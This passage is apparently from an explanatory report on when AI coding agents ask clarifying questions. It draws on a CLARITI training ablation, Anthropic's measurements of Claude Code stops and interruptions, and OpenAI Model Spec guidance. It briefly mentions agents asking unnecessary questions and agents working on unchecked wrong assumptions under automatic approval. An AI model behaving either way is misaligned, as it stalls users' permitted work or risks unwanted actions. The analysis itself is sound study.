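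Most of the improvement came from the GRPO stage. Fine-tuning alone raised success only to 24.2%. Training without the relevance score gave 32.0%, and training without the answerability score gave 24.4%. The researchers take the 24.4% result as evidence that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's input and make it do worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the answerability score lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. The fine-tuned model's share was higher, at 38%, yet it solved hardly any more issues than an agent with no questions. It may have asked too few questions, at only 1.5 per issue.

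Every test issue was incomplete, so the experiment doesn't measure how often CLARITI would question a user who had already given enough detail. The Sonnet models avoided unnecessary questions by reading the code before asking, which CLARITI can't do. The researchers say that GPT-5 is still better at spotting gaps that only someone who understands the code would notice.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

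Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification when people used it for their own work in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

A permission request differs from a clarifying question because it shows the user what the agent is about to do, but not what it has assumed about the task. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the agent needs permission to run commands or edit files, and users can turn on automatic approval. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. With automatic approval on, the agent can do more work based on a wrong assumption before anyone notices, unless it decides to ask.

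Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
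| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly to clarify vague or incomplete requests, although offering a choice of approaches often serves the same purpose. The largest group of interruptions suggests that Claude Code sometimes kept working when it lacked a fact the user knew. Some of those interruptions will have corrected ordinary mistakes, which no question would have prevented.

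The higher rate of questions on complex tasks doesn't show that Claude Code asks at the right moments. Complex tasks have more points where the user might want a say, so an agent that asked at random points would also ask more often on such tasks. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the rate.

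The same study suggests that most wrong guesses do little harm. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who is watching can usually correct a mistake quickly. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The more harmful wrong guesses occur in the rare long runs. In autumn 2025, only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. The data on questions comes from interactive sessions, so it offers little evidence about unattended agents, for which a question causes the longest delay.

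### What developers say they want

In the same study, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under this version, the assistant should avoid such mistakes by considering which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and asking when appropriate. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a general rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions among that version's guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override.

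OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Under the new guidance, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might regret a request on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision.

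Under the new Spec, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. A separate rule on controlling and communicating side effects has moved to a lower level of authority, where users can override it.

These rules describe OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's German news report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The report also describes a rule that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when a case is unclear or sensitive or an action would be costly. In the Spec's example, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. Asking about every invoice would defeat the purpose of the agent,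 but a payment to the wrong account could be hard to recover, so D is large enough to justify a question even if the new details are probably genuine.
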